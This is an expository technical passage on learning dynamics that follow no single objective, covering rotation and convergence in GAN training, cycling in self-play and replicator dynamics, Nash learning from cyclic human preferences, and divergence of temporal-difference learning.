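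(x, y) → (x − η(y + ηx), y + η(x − ηy))

The new terms, −η²x and −η²y, pull both weights towards zero. Each step multiplies the squared radius by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for any η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, the radius shrinks to 0.61 of its starting value in 100 steps.

Each step needs two gradient computations. Gidel and colleagues avoid the second by reusing the gradient from the previous trial point. In tests on CIFAR-10, their methods improved two standard measures of image quality by 4–6% over an earlier published result.

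Random batches can remove the benefit of extragradient. *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (2019) constructs a bilinear game with a small penalty on the weights where extragradient converges with full gradients but diverges with stochastic ones. The noise grows with the distance from the equilibrium, so it never becomes small compared with the weak pull toward it.

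### Attraction and rotation

*The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) splits the Jacobian J of F for a game into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A. The same split separated the spiral's inward pull from its rotation, and the spiral is itself a game, with losses L₁ = x² + xy and L₂ = y² − xy.

If A is zero everywhere, the field passes the symmetry test and the players' separate steps amount to descent on one scalar. Balduzzi and colleagues call this a potential game. If S is zero everywhere, they call it a Hamiltonian game, after the formulation of mechanics in which a system moves without changing its energy. The conserved quantity is

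H = ½‖F‖²

The gradient of H is JᵀF, which equals AᵀF when S is zero. Along the flow, H changes at the rate −F·AᵀF, which is zero because A is antisymmetric. In the bilinear game, H is ½(x² + y²), so its contours are the circles that the weights follow. H and the starting point determine the orbit, but training does not decrease H.

In a Hamiltonian game, gradient descent on H leads to a local Nash equilibrium if the Jacobian is invertible and H grows without limit far from the origin. In other games it can end at a point that is not an equilibrium, because H is zero at every critical point, including maxima. For a single player with the loss −x², H is 2x², and descent on H ends at the maximum of the loss.

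Exactly Hamiltonian games are also rare. A field whose Jacobian is antisymmetric everywhere must be linear in the weights, apart from a constant, which rules out deep networks. The split is more useful as a local description. Balduzzi and colleagues use it this way in symplectic gradient adjustment, which replaces F with F + λAᵀF. In the bilinear game, AᵀF is (x, y), so with λ = η the method takes the same steps as extragradient. The sign of λ must suit the game, because the wrong sign can attract training to an unstable point.

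Letcher and colleagues tested the adjustment on a GAN trained to reproduce 16 clusters of points in a plane. Simultaneous gradient descent failed completely, while the adjusted method converged quickly. On a single 75-dimensional Gaussian cloud, an ordinary GAN trained with RMSProp learned the correct spread in only one direction, while the adjusted method learned approximately the correct spread in every direction.

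### Opposed losses without cycles

Opposed losses don't always cause rotation. With L₁ = x² − y² and L₂ = y² − x², the losses sum to zero, yet F = (2x, 2y) is the gradient of x² + y² and both weights go straight to zero. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example L₁ = x² + y² and L₂ = −(x² + y²), which has the potential x² − y². There x converges to zero and y diverges, without rotation.

In any two-player zero-sum game, the mixed second derivatives of L₁ and L₂ are equal and opposite. The Jacobian can be symmetric only if these derivatives are zero, so a potential exists exactly when the loss is a function of the first player's weights plus a function of the second's, with no interaction between the players to cause rotation.

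A game with rotation can still converge if S pulls inward strongly enough. If an eigenvalue of the Jacobian is a + bi with a positive, simultaneous steps shrink the corresponding displacement only when

η < 2a/(a² + b²)

For the spiral, this gives the limit of 0.8 found earlier. With a = 0.01 and b = 1, the limit is 0.02, and convergence takes thousands of steps. In a run of limited length, weak attraction combined with strong rotation can therefore look much like a cycle.

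### A game that no method can settle

Extragradient and similar methods suggest that a clever enough algorithm might always converge. Letcher proved that none can, using the game

L₁ = x⁶/6 − x²/2 + xy + g(x, y)

L₂ = y⁶/6 − y²/2 − xy − g(x, y)

where g(x, y) = ¼[y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²)]. Both losses are analytic and go to infinity in every direction, so a single loss with these properties would guarantee that gradient descent converges at a suitable learning rate. But the only critical point of the game is the origin, where each player's loss has a strict local maximum in that player's own weight.

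Any algorithm then has only four possible outcomes. The weights may diverge while both losses go to infinity. They may converge to the maximum, where either player could immediately lower its loss by moving away. They may stop at a noncritical point, where at least one player's gradient is nonzero. Or they may stay bounded without ever converging, which Letcher calls cycling even if the path does not repeat exactly. In 1,000 test runs with small learning rates, existing methods, including extragradient and symplectic gradient adjustment, cycled every time.

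A single loss cannot produce this situation. If it is continuous and goes to infinity in every direction, it has a minimum, which is a critical point and not a strict maximum. In Letcher's game, each player has a best reply to any value the other chooses, but no pair (x, y) consists of best replies to each other, since such a pair would be another critical point.

A simpler zero-sum game in the same paper makes the mechanism visible:

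L₁ = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4 = −L₂

The game's only critical point is again a strict maximum at the origin. Under gradient flow, half the squared radius changes at the rate x² + y² − x⁴ − y⁴. This rate is positive inside the unit circle, except at the origin, and negative beyond radius √2. The weights therefore end up in the ring between these radii, which contains no critical point where they could stop. Looking ahead doesn't help, because each player's own loss pushes its weight away from the origin. Letcher proves that a wide range of methods, including extragradient, almost surely cycle in this game when their steps are small enough.

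This also explains why some games have no measure of progress. If this game had one, a bounded run could approach only points where the algorithm stops. But the game's only critical point is the maximum, which a reasonable algorithm avoids.

A good equilibrium does not by itself restore the guarantee. Letcher alters the first game inside a small disc, turning its maximum into a strict minimum that attracts nearby weights. For any fixed distribution of starting weights, the disc can be made so small that training almost never reaches this minimum.

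These games have two weights and were built to have no satisfactory outcome. Letcher leaves open whether GANs behave this way. GAN losses might have stable points with large regions of attraction, and finding out requires measurements on trained networks.

### Stable points that are not Nash equilibria

A GAN can also settle at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. Consider

L₁ = −x²/2 − 2xy,  L₂ = y² + 2xy

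At the origin, the first player's loss is at a maximum in x when y is held fixed. Gradient flow still spirals into the origin, because the Jacobian of the two players' gradients has eigenvalues of about 0.5 ± 1.3i, with positive real parts. If x becomes positive, y falls, and once y is below −x/2, the first player's gradient pushes x back toward zero.

Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, call this dynamic stability and compare it to a ball on a rotating saddle. The ball would roll off a stationary saddle, but a fast enough rotation keeps it near the centre.

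Training can also move away from a Nash equilibrium. With L₁ = x²/2 + 2xy and L₂ = y²/2 + 2xy, the origin is a Nash equilibrium because each player is at its own minimum there. But the game has the potential x²/2 + y²/2 + 2xy, and the origin is a saddle of that potential, so almost every run leaves it. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game at an equilibrium where each player's loss curves strictly upward in its own weights, because the interaction terms cancel out of S.

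### Rotation in trained GANs

Berard and colleagues tested whether the rotation seen in toy games also occurs in realistic ones. They trained GANs on a one-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, using both the usual generator loss and WGAN-GP, a Wasserstein GAN with a penalty on the discriminator's slope.

They first computed the cosine of the angle between the update direction and the straight line from the initial weights to the final ones, at points along that line and a little beyond it. Pure attraction would give a cosine of 1 before the endpoint and −1 after it. Pure rotation would give values near zero, with a bump close to the endpoint. All the trained GANs showed the bump, and most also showed the change of sign, which indicates a mixture of rotation and attraction.

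The second measurement was of the Jacobian's largest eigenvalues at the endpoint. Many had large imaginary parts, which confirms the rotation. With the usual loss, they clustered near the imaginary axis, where attraction is weak. With WGAN-GP, more of them lay to the right of that axis. On the mixture of Gaussians, the gradient became small under extragradient but kept fluctuating under ordinary gradient descent.

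Most of the endpoints appeared to be stable, but the generator was always at a saddle point of its own loss, not a minimum, because the Hessian of that loss had clearly negative eigenvalues. On CIFAR-10 with the usual loss, the discriminator was at a saddle point too. Training therefore did not reach a Nash equilibrium. The GANs still scored well on standard measures of image quality, including some whose endpoints had unstable directions, so a Nash equilibrium was not necessary for good images.

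The evidence against a Nash equilibrium is stronger than the evidence for stability. One clearly negative eigenvalue of a player's Hessian rules out a local Nash equilibrium. Stability requires every eigenvalue of the Jacobian to have a positive real part, and Berard and colleagues computed only the largest ones. Their main results on images come from a version of Adam with extragradient steps. Ordinary Adam gave similar results but sometimes ended at unstable points.

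Later measurements also found rotation. *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (2024) tracked the Jacobian of a GAN during training and found that its eigenvalues grew and spread over a wider range of angles in the complex plane. So a learning rate that suits the start of training may not suit the end. *Limited-Memory LRSGA* (2025) estimated the Jacobian near the end of training and interpreted the result as lightly damped rotation.

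Simplified models help identify what else decides the outcome. *Exploring the Precise Dynamics of Single-Layer GAN Models* (2024) describes earlier work in which the learning rates, relative to the strength of the noise, determined whether a single-layer GAN converged, oscillated or suffered mode collapse (producing only a narrow range of samples). *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (2026) finds possible equilibria that it calls a "pure stalemate", in which the two networks are partly aligned with each other but not with the structure of the data.

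### Penalties that damp the rotation

Changing the losses can add the attraction towards the equilibrium that the original game lacks. A common change is to penalise the squared slope of the discriminator's score with respect to its input. In the bilinear game that slope is y, so the discriminator's loss becomes −xy + γy²/2. The equilibrium stays at the origin, but the Jacobian now has rows (0, 1) and (−1, γ), and its eigenvalues have positive real parts for every γ > 0. With γ = 1 and η = 0.1, 100 simultaneous steps bring the weights roughly a hundred times closer to the equilibrium.

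The penalty works because once the generator has matched the data, a flat discriminator no longer pushes it. WGAN-GP instead penalises slopes that differ from 1, so the discriminator still pushes the generator at the equilibrium, and training can fail to converge. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) adds damping to the generator. In its toy model, a penalty that pulls the generator towards a running average of its past weights is enough for training to converge from starting points near the equilibrium.

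Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, tested how far such local guarantees extend, using a relativistic loss, which scores each artificial sample against a real one. With the classic loss, a generator can succeed by moving all its samples just across a single boundary, even if they cover only part of the data. Earlier work had proved that the relativistic loss has no bad local minima of this kind, but Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent on it does not always converge without a penalty. With a slope penalty on either real or artificial samples, it converges from nearby starting points.

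Their experiment used images made from three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. With a penalty on real samples only, training soon diverged under both losses, despite the local guarantee. Adding a penalty on generated samples made both runs stable. The classic loss then covered 693 of the combinations, and the relativistic loss covered all 1,000.

Huang and colleagues attribute the divergence to the start of training, when the networks are far from equilibrium. A powerful discriminator can be flat on the real samples and still very steep on the generated ones. In the same paper, however, a simplified version of the image generator StyleGAN2 trained stably on photographs of faces with a penalty on real samples only.

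Replacing the baseline's loss with the relativistic loss and both penalties improved the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of image quality where lower is better, only from 12.46 to 11.65. Modernising the two networks then reduced it to 7.05. Most of the gain therefore came from the architecture, although Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss allowed them to change the architecture freely.

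## Self-play and policies that chase each other

The two networks of a GAN have different tasks, but in self-play a single policy learns a game by playing against copies of itself, so both players have the same weights. Sharing weights still doesn't give training a useful objective. In a symmetric zero-sum game, a policy's expected reward against an exact copy is zero however well it plays, so we can't use the reward to predict where training will settle.

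Suppose each round of training in rock-paper-scissors produces the policy that best beats the previous one. If the first policy always plays rock, the second always plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each policy wins every game against its predecessor, yet the fourth is identical to the first. The only Nash equilibrium is to play each action with probability ⅓.

### Circling the equilibrium

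Replicator dynamics is a gradual version of this chase. Let r, p and s be the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, and let a win earn 1 and a loss −1. Against a copy of the policy, rock earns s − p on average, paper r − s, and scissors p − r. Each probability grows in proportion to itself and to how far its action's reward exceeds the policy's average, which is zero here:

dr/dt = r(s − p),  dp/dt = p(r − s),  ds/dt = s(p − r)

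The equations come from biology, where r, p and s are the shares of three types in a population. They also describe a policy that has one weight θ per action, if each action's probability is proportional to e^θ and each weight changes at a rate equal to its action's expected reward.

Dividing each equation by its own probability and adding the results gives

d log(rps)/dt = (s − p) + (r − s) + (p − r) = 0

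The product rps therefore keeps its starting value. It is largest at the equilibrium, where it equals 1/27. A policy that starts at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) has a product of 1/32, so it circles the equilibrium without ever reaching it, and each probability swings between about 0.19 and 0.5.

The average over time does settle at the equilibrium. The change in log r over a time T is the integral of s − p. Because the product stays constant, no probability can approach zero, so log r stays bounded. Its change divided by T therefore tends to zero as T grows, which means the averages of s and p become equal. The same argument for log p shows that the averages of r and s become equal, so all three averages tend to ⅓.

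*From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) extends this picture to symmetric zero-sum games with any number of actions. If some equilibrium uses every action, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from it to the current policy stays constant, and almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its start infinitely often. With more than three actions, the path need not repeat exactly. If no equilibrium uses every action, the actions that appear in no equilibrium die out. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) proves similar recurrence for some games whose payoffs change during play, and proves that the time average converges in them.

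The closed orbits depend on wins and losses cancelling exactly. Suppose a win earns b and a loss costs a. The product then obeys

d log(rps)/dt = (b − a)(1 − 3(rp + ps + sr))

The second bracket is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. If b is larger than a, the product rises and the policy spirals into the equilibrium. If b is smaller, the policy spirals outwards and spends longer and longer near always playing rock, then near always playing paper, then near always playing scissors. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) notes that in this case even the policy's time average doesn't converge, but keeps moving around a triangle inside the space of policies.

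### What discrete updates do

Real training takes finite steps. The discrete counterpart of replicator dynamics is the multiplicative weights update, which multiplies each action's probability by e^(εu), where u is the action's expected reward and ε the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In rock-paper-scissors, one step changes the log of the product by

−3 log(r e^(εu_r) + p e^(εu_p) + s e^(εu_s))

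The rewards average zero under the policy and the exponential curves upwards, so the sum in the bracket is more than 1 unless all three actions earn the same. The product therefore falls at every step unless the policy is at the equilibrium, and the policy spirals outwards, much as simultaneous steps do in the bilinear game. Near the equilibrium, with ε = 0.1, a circuit takes about 109 steps and the distance from the equilibrium doubles about every 417 steps.

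Cheung's *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* proves that this happens in every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all actions. For any constant step size up to ¼ and any non-equilibrium start that gives every action positive probability, play converges to the boundary, where at least one probability is zero. Bailey and Piliouras independently found the same movement away from the equilibrium in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (2018).

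Play can converge to the boundary without settling at one point on it. Cheung shows that if the equilibrium is unique and the steps are small enough, at least two probabilities repeatedly fall below any threshold, however small, and then recover to above a fixed level. A policy that seems to have permanently stopped playing rock may therefore return to it much later. According to *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), play concentrates around nearly deterministic choices when the updates use randomly sampled actions instead of exact expected rewards. The equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, is to choose each action with equal probability.

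### The average policy and the latest one

The time average is more reliable. If the number of steps T is known in advance, a step size proportional to 1/√T brings the average policy to within an error of order 1/√T of an equilibrium. With a constant step size ε, the standard proof only bounds the error by an amount proportional to ε. Cheung points out that this leaves open whether the average converges.

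The average policy is also awkward to use with neural networks. A network's output is not linear in its weights, so averaging the weights usually doesn't average the policies. A developer can store many old versions and pick one at random for each game, or train another network to imitate the mixture. These options require extra storage or training, so researchers look for methods whose latest policy converges.

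One such method is the optimistic multiplicative weights update, which uses the most recent rewards to predict the next ones, similar to extragradient's look-ahead step. In two-player zero-sum games, its latest policy converges to an equilibrium. But *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) describes a lower bound showing that this convergence can be arbitrarily slow, with no rate that holds across all games, although the average policy has an error of order 1/T after T steps. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) explains that the best possible rate for the latest policy is not fully understood even for bilinear games.

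### Games with a potential

In some games a scalar does predict where play settles. Monderer and Shapley defined potential games in 1996. A game has an exact potential Φ if, whenever one player alone changes its action, that player's payoff and Φ change by the same amount. So whenever a player improves its own payoff this way, Φ rises too. With finitely many actions, a series of such improvements must eventually end at a Nash equilibrium.

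Rock-paper-scissors doesn't meet this definition. Suppose both players start on rock. The first switches to paper and gains 1. The second switches to scissors and gains 2. The first then switches back to rock and gains 2. Finally, the second switches back to rock and gains 1. Both players are back where they began, but their gains add up to 6. If the game had a potential, the gains would add up to zero, for the same reason that a gradient sums to zero around a closed loop.

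In the simplest potential games, all players receive the same payoff. Suppose two copies of a policy each choose left or right. Each earns 2 if both choose right, 1 if both choose left, and 0 otherwise. If the policy chooses right with probability x, then right earns 2x on average and left earns 1 − x. Under replicator dynamics, x rises to 1 from any start above ⅓ and falls to 0 from any start below it. The average payoff, 2x² + (1 − x)², increases all the way in both cases, so training should end at one of the two conventions, and the starting policy determines which.

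Hofbauer and Sigmund show that in such games replicator dynamics is gradient ascent on half the average payoff, if distances are stretched near the edges of the policy space, where at least one probability is small. This is another case where a potential can be seen only in suitable coordinates.

Markov potential games extend the idea to games that move through a series of states, as most reinforcement learning problems do. Φ now depends on the players' whole policies, and if one player changes its policy, its expected total reward from any starting state changes by the same amount as Φ. Each player's reward and Φ therefore have the same gradient with respect to that player's weights, so players who each follow their own gradient together perform gradient ascent on Φ.

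A game with several states may not be a potential game even if every state is one. Suppose the players choose rock, paper or scissors in a first state that pays nothing. Their choices determine the next state, which pays each player a fixed amount, equal to the usual result of those choices. Actions don't affect the payoff within any state, so each state trivially has a potential. But the whole game is equivalent to rock-paper-scissors, which has no potential.

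### An impossibility theorem

Since replicator dynamics fails to settle, one might look for a better rule. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that no rule of a certain kind works for every game. Let X be the set of all combinations of the players' mixed strategies, where a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. The theorem concerns rules φ that meet these conditions:

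- φ is deterministic and continuous, and gives the position φ(t, x) that play reaches at time t from the start x. The next position depends only on the current one, so running φ for a time t and then for t′ is the same as running it for t + t′.
- Every Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of φ.
- There is a continuous function V from X to [0, 1] that strictly decreases along the path from every point that is not a Nash equilibrium.
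- V has the same value at all equilibria in the same connected component, meaning a connected piece of the set of equilibria.

There is a game for which no rule meets all four conditions, in either continuous or discrete time. V is a Lyapunov function, so the theorem concerns one kind of convergence, the kind guided by a scalar.

The proof uses a game with two players and three actions each, whose equilibria form a closed loop. If V existed, the points where V is very small would form a thin tube around the loop, with a hole in the middle. The rule φ would carry all of X into this tube and keep it there. Because this motion is continuous, X and the tube would need to have the same kinds of holes, but X has none.

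This game is degenerate, meaning its loop of equilibria depends on exact coincidences among the payoffs. For every non-degenerate game, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that meets all the conditions. The rule moves play straight toward one chosen equilibrium and slows to a stop at any equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors has a unique equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't explain why self-play circles there, which is a result of the learning rule.

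A second theorem covers approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating. For a positive-volume set of games, no rule can both stay fixed at every approximate equilibrium and converge to them in the sense above. Neither theorem applies to rules with random steps, and the argument needs further assumptions for rules with memory.

The last condition on V is essential. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that without it, convergent rules exist even for the degenerate game. But a rule that heads straight for an equilibrium has to find it first, and no efficient way to do that in general is known. They conjecture that for every convergent rule, even a single step is hard to compute in some games, and they have proved this for two families of rules. They also proved that an efficiently computable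 rule cannot have an efficiently computable Lyapunov function that strictly decreases away from equilibria, unless PPAD and CLS, two classes of computational problems that most researchers think are different, are the same. A scalar that predicts convergence may therefore exist but be impractical to compute.

### A slowly moving reference policy

For zero-sum games, a change to the rewards makes the latest policy converge. Choose a reference policy m and replace the reward uᵢ of action i with

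uᵢ − τ log(xᵢ/mᵢ)

where xᵢ is the action's current probability and τ > 0 sets the strength of the change. An action that has become more common than in the reference policy now earns less, and one that has become rarer earns more.

The modified game has one equilibrium x*, provided that m uses every action. Under replicator dynamics in a symmetric zero-sum game, the KL divergence D from x* to the current policy x obeys

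dD/dt = −τ[KL(x*‖x) + KL(x‖x*)]

The rotation drops out of this equation because the game's payoffs cancel, and what remains is negative everywhere except at x*. The first term in the bracket is D itself, so D shrinks at least as fast as e^(−τt). In the original game, τ is zero and D stays constant.

However, x* usually differs from the equilibrium of the original game. To correct this, training runs until the policy settles, then starts again with the settled policy as the new reference. In rock-paper-scissors, each round raises the log of the product rps by three times the KL divergence between the new and old reference policies. With τ = 0.2, if the policy is already close to (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), each round reduces its distance from that point to about a third. A smaller τ brings the policy closer per round, but each round takes longer to settle.

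*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied this loop to Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces from each other. The system, DeepNash, used a deep residual network and learned how to place and move its pieces from scratch through self-play. It reached the level of human experts without searching ahead or explicitly modelling its opponent, whereas earlier systems for Go, chess and poker relied on search. The paper also reports that DeepNash empirically converged to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Success against experts is only indirect evidence of this, because a policy can beat strong players and still lose to an opponent trained specifically to exploit it.

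### Preferences that form a cycle

The same mathematics applies to language models when people's preferences form a cycle. Suppose a model can give response A, B or C to a prompt, and people prefer A to B with probability 0.9, B to C with probability 0.6, and C to A with probability 0.6.

Fine-tuning on human preferences usually begins by fitting a scalar reward. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response i to response j is

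1/(1 + e^(rⱼ − rᵢ))

where rᵢ and rⱼ are their rewards. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the best fit ranks the responses by their total win probabilities, which are 1.3 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.7 for B. The fitted rewards are about 0.42, 0 and −0.42.

| Comparison | Actual probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| B preferred to C | 0.60 | 0.40 |
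| C preferred to A | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The fitted model predicts the wrong winner in two of the three comparisons. A policy that maximises the reward always gives A, although people prefer C to A 60% of the time. The ranking also depends on how often annotators compare each pair. If they compare A with B less than a quarter as often as each of the other pairs, the order reverses and B comes first.

Munos and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They fit a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. They then train toward a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. This policy is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and the preference model determines the winner. In the example, it gives C with probability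 ⅔ and A and B with probability ⅙ each. Every response wins half the time against this mixture. The equilibrium depends only on the preference probabilities, so it doesn't change if annotators compare some pairs more often than others, as long as the preference model is accurate.

Self-play can cycle around the equilibrium instead of reaching it, as in rock-paper-scissors. Under replicator dynamics, the policy would circle the equilibrium mixture, keeping p(A)·p(B)·p(C)⁴ constant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an analysis by Munos and colleagues of a version that penalises KL divergence from a reference policy. The penalty damps the rotation, but it can also change which response is most likely. With a uniform reference policy and the win probability as the reward, C is the most likely response only if the penalty's weight, τ, is below about 0.16.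 Above that, A is the most likely, as it is under the scalar reward. Using a preference model therefore doesn't by itself guarantee that the trained policy will favour the same response as the equilibrium.

The preference model must also be able to represent a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested this with data derived from UltraFeedback, a collection of language model responses rated on several qualities. For each prompt, three responses formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. The paper compared its own model, HRC, with an earlier one, GPM. HRC separates the ranked part of the preferences from the cyclic part.

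Accuracy rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned to recognise the best response, and then to 100% as they learned the cycle. A plateau at 75% is expected because the best response appears in three of the six pairs and guessing gets half of the other three right. No scalar reward could exceed 83%, since any ranking gets at least one pair in the cycle wrong. HRC completed the first stage faster than a four-dimensional GPM and ended with higher accuracy, while a two-dimensional GPM failed to learn the cycle. The experiment tested how well the models predicted preferences, not whether a language model trained on those predictions gives better answers.

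### Are real preferences nearly transitive?

A defender of scalar rewards can reply that such cycles are rare. If the Bradley–Terry model fits people's preferences exactly, the response with the highest reward beats every other more than half the time. The Nash equilibrium then always gives that response, so solving for it gives the same result as maximizing the reward. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* had to construct its cycles, but this is only weak evidence that they are rare, because a controlled test needs known cycles however common they are in practice.

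*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that human preferences do form cycles when different attributes decide different comparisons. A group can also have cyclic preferences even if none of its members does. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. These are reasons to think cycles can occur, but they don't establish how often they do.

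One way to measure this is to count the cycles among triples of options and compare the count with what chance would produce. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) sets up such a test for language models' choices between films, with two baselines. In the first, a fair coin decides each pair, which would make a quarter of all triples cyclic. In the second, the choices come from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. This model has a scalar reward but still produces some cycles, because a weaker option sometimes wins by luck, so only an excess over the second baseline is evidence against a scalar reward.

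The same test on human data needs several responses to each prompt and many judgements of each pair. With only two responses per prompt, as in many preference datasets, no cycle can appear. It takes about 100 judgements of a pair before a true preference of 60% is typically two standard errors away from an even split.

Even when preferences are perfectly transitive, a scalar reward may not rank the right response first. Suppose people prefer A to B and A to C with probability 0.6, and B to C with probability 0.95. There is no cycle, and A beats both alternatives. But B's win probabilities add up to 1.35 and A's to only 1.2, so if each pair is compared equally often, the fitted reward ranks B first. The defender's reply therefore requires both that cycles are rare and that the strengths of people's preferences are close to those of a Bradley–Terry model.

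## Two reinforcement learning updates without an objective

Even when a single policy learns from an undisputed reward, its updates may not follow the gradient of any function. This is true of two widely used methods: temporal-difference (TD) learning, which estimates future reward, and a common form of the policy gradient, which changes the policy directly. Both treat something that depends on the weights as if it were constant.

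### Learning a value from the next value

An agent moves through a series of states and receives a reward at each step. Its return is the sum of these rewards, with later ones scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. The value V(s) of a state s is the expected return from that state under a given policy. If s′ is the next state, then V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)].

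TD learning, which Sutton proposed in 1988, trains a model V_w with weights w to satisfy this equation. After each step it computes the error

δ = r + γV_w(s′) − V_w(s)

and changes the weights to

w + ηδ∇V_w(s)

The target r + γV_w(s′) contains the model's own estimate of the next state's value. This is called bootstrapping, and it lets training use each step immediately instead of waiting for the full return.

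The gradient of δ²/2 is −δ(∇V_w(s) − γ∇V_w(s′)). The TD update resembles gradient descent on δ²/2 but drops the term γ∇V_w(s′), as *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) points out, so researchers call it a semi-gradient method. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Barnard (1993) with showing that bootstrapping methods are not true gradient descent.

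Restoring the term is difficult when the next state is random. The aim is to keep the average error from each state small, but squaring the error of one sampled step also penalises random variation in the target. Correcting for this takes two independent samples of the next state, and an agent in a real environment usually gets only one.

The symmetry test confirms that no potential exists in general. Suppose an agent visits three states in a fixed cycle, and the model has a separate weight for each state's value. The update for state 1 depends on the value of state 2, but the update for state 2 depends on the value of state 3 and not on that of state 1, so the Jacobian of the average update is asymmetric. It has complex eigenvalues for any γ > 0, so rescaling the weights can't make it symmetric.

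In some environments, the TD update does have a potential. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) shows that when values are linear in the weights, the average TD step is closely related to the gradient of a quadratic. The step is exactly a gradient if the sequence of states satisfies detailed balance, but in general it also has an antisymmetric part.

### Where on-policy TD learning settles

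Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* that TD learning can converge without a potential. Their theorem covers linear models, in which V_w(s) is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state. It requires linearly independent features, a fixed policy, a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace, and training on states in the order the agent visits them. Under these and some technical conditions, the weights converge with probability one to a unique point w*.

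Two operations define the point w*. The first, T, replaces the value of every state with the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The model may not be able to represent the resulting function, so the second, Π, replaces it with the closest function the model can represent. At w*, applying T and then Π leaves the values unchanged.

"Closest" here refers to a distance in which each state counts in proportion to the time the agent spends there. Averaging over next states cannot increase this distance, because one step of the policy leaves those proportions unchanged. T therefore shrinks the distance between any two value functions by at least a factor of γ, and Π never increases it. If g(w) is the average update, it follows that

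(w − w*)·g(w) ≤ −(1 − γ)‖V_w − V_w*‖²

The average update always has a component towards w*. For small steps, the squared distance ‖w − w*‖² is a Lyapunov function, as x² + y² was for the spiral. The 1997 result holds only in the limit of infinitely many training steps. *Finite-Time Error Bounds For Linear Stochastic Approximation and TD Learning* (2019) used a Lyapunov function to bound the error after a finite number of steps.

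The limit usually has a larger error than the best approximation the features allow. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that the limit's error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error. Pythagoras' theorem gives a tighter factor, 1/√(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.9, these factors are 10 and about 2.3.

A model with one weight can come close to the tighter limit. Suppose an agent alternates between states A and B, and the model values them at w and 2w. Leaving A earns 1 and leaving B earns nothing. With γ = 0.9 the true values are 5.26 and 4.74. The best fit is w = 2.95, with a root-mean-square error of 1.83. TD learning instead settles at w = 0.71, where the error is 3.98, or 2.2 times as large. (The theorem formally excludes states that recur with a fixed period, but Tsitsiklis and Van Roy note that the proof doesn't need this condition.)

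The error bound improves if the target includes more of the actual rewards before it bootstraps. TD(λ) does this by averaging over targets of different lengths, weighted by a parameter λ between 0 and 1. The factor in the original bound becomes (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ), which falls to 1 at λ = 1, where the target no longer bootstraps. In experiments, however, learning is often faster with λ below 1.

### Updating from only one state

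Now remove the reward, so that the correct value of both states is 0, and update the weight only on steps from A to B. The error is 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w, and the slope of A's value is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update changes w to

w + 0.1 × 0.8w = 1.08w

The weight grows by 8% per step, reaching about 2,200 times its starting value after 100 steps. Each update raises A's value towards B's, but because the two states share a weight, B's value rises twice as much. The weight grows whenever γ is above ½, and a smaller learning rate only slows the growth. Josiah Hanna uses the same example with γ = 0.99 in lecture slides at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

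The dropped gradient term would have prevented this, because with it each step would multiply w by 0.936. The only fixed point of the TD update is still w = 0, so we can't tell from the fixed point alone whether training will reach it.

Divergence here depends on three ingredients, which together are known as the "deadly triad":

- Function approximation means that changing the value of one state also changes the values of others. With separate weights for A and B, the value of A would converge, though to 0.9 times whatever value B started with.
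- Bootstrapping uses the model's own estimates in the target. With the actual return of 0 as the target, w would shrink by 10% per step.
- Off-policy learning uses states in different proportions from those in which the policy being evaluated visits them. If the agent updated on the step back from B too, w would shrink by about 16% per round trip.

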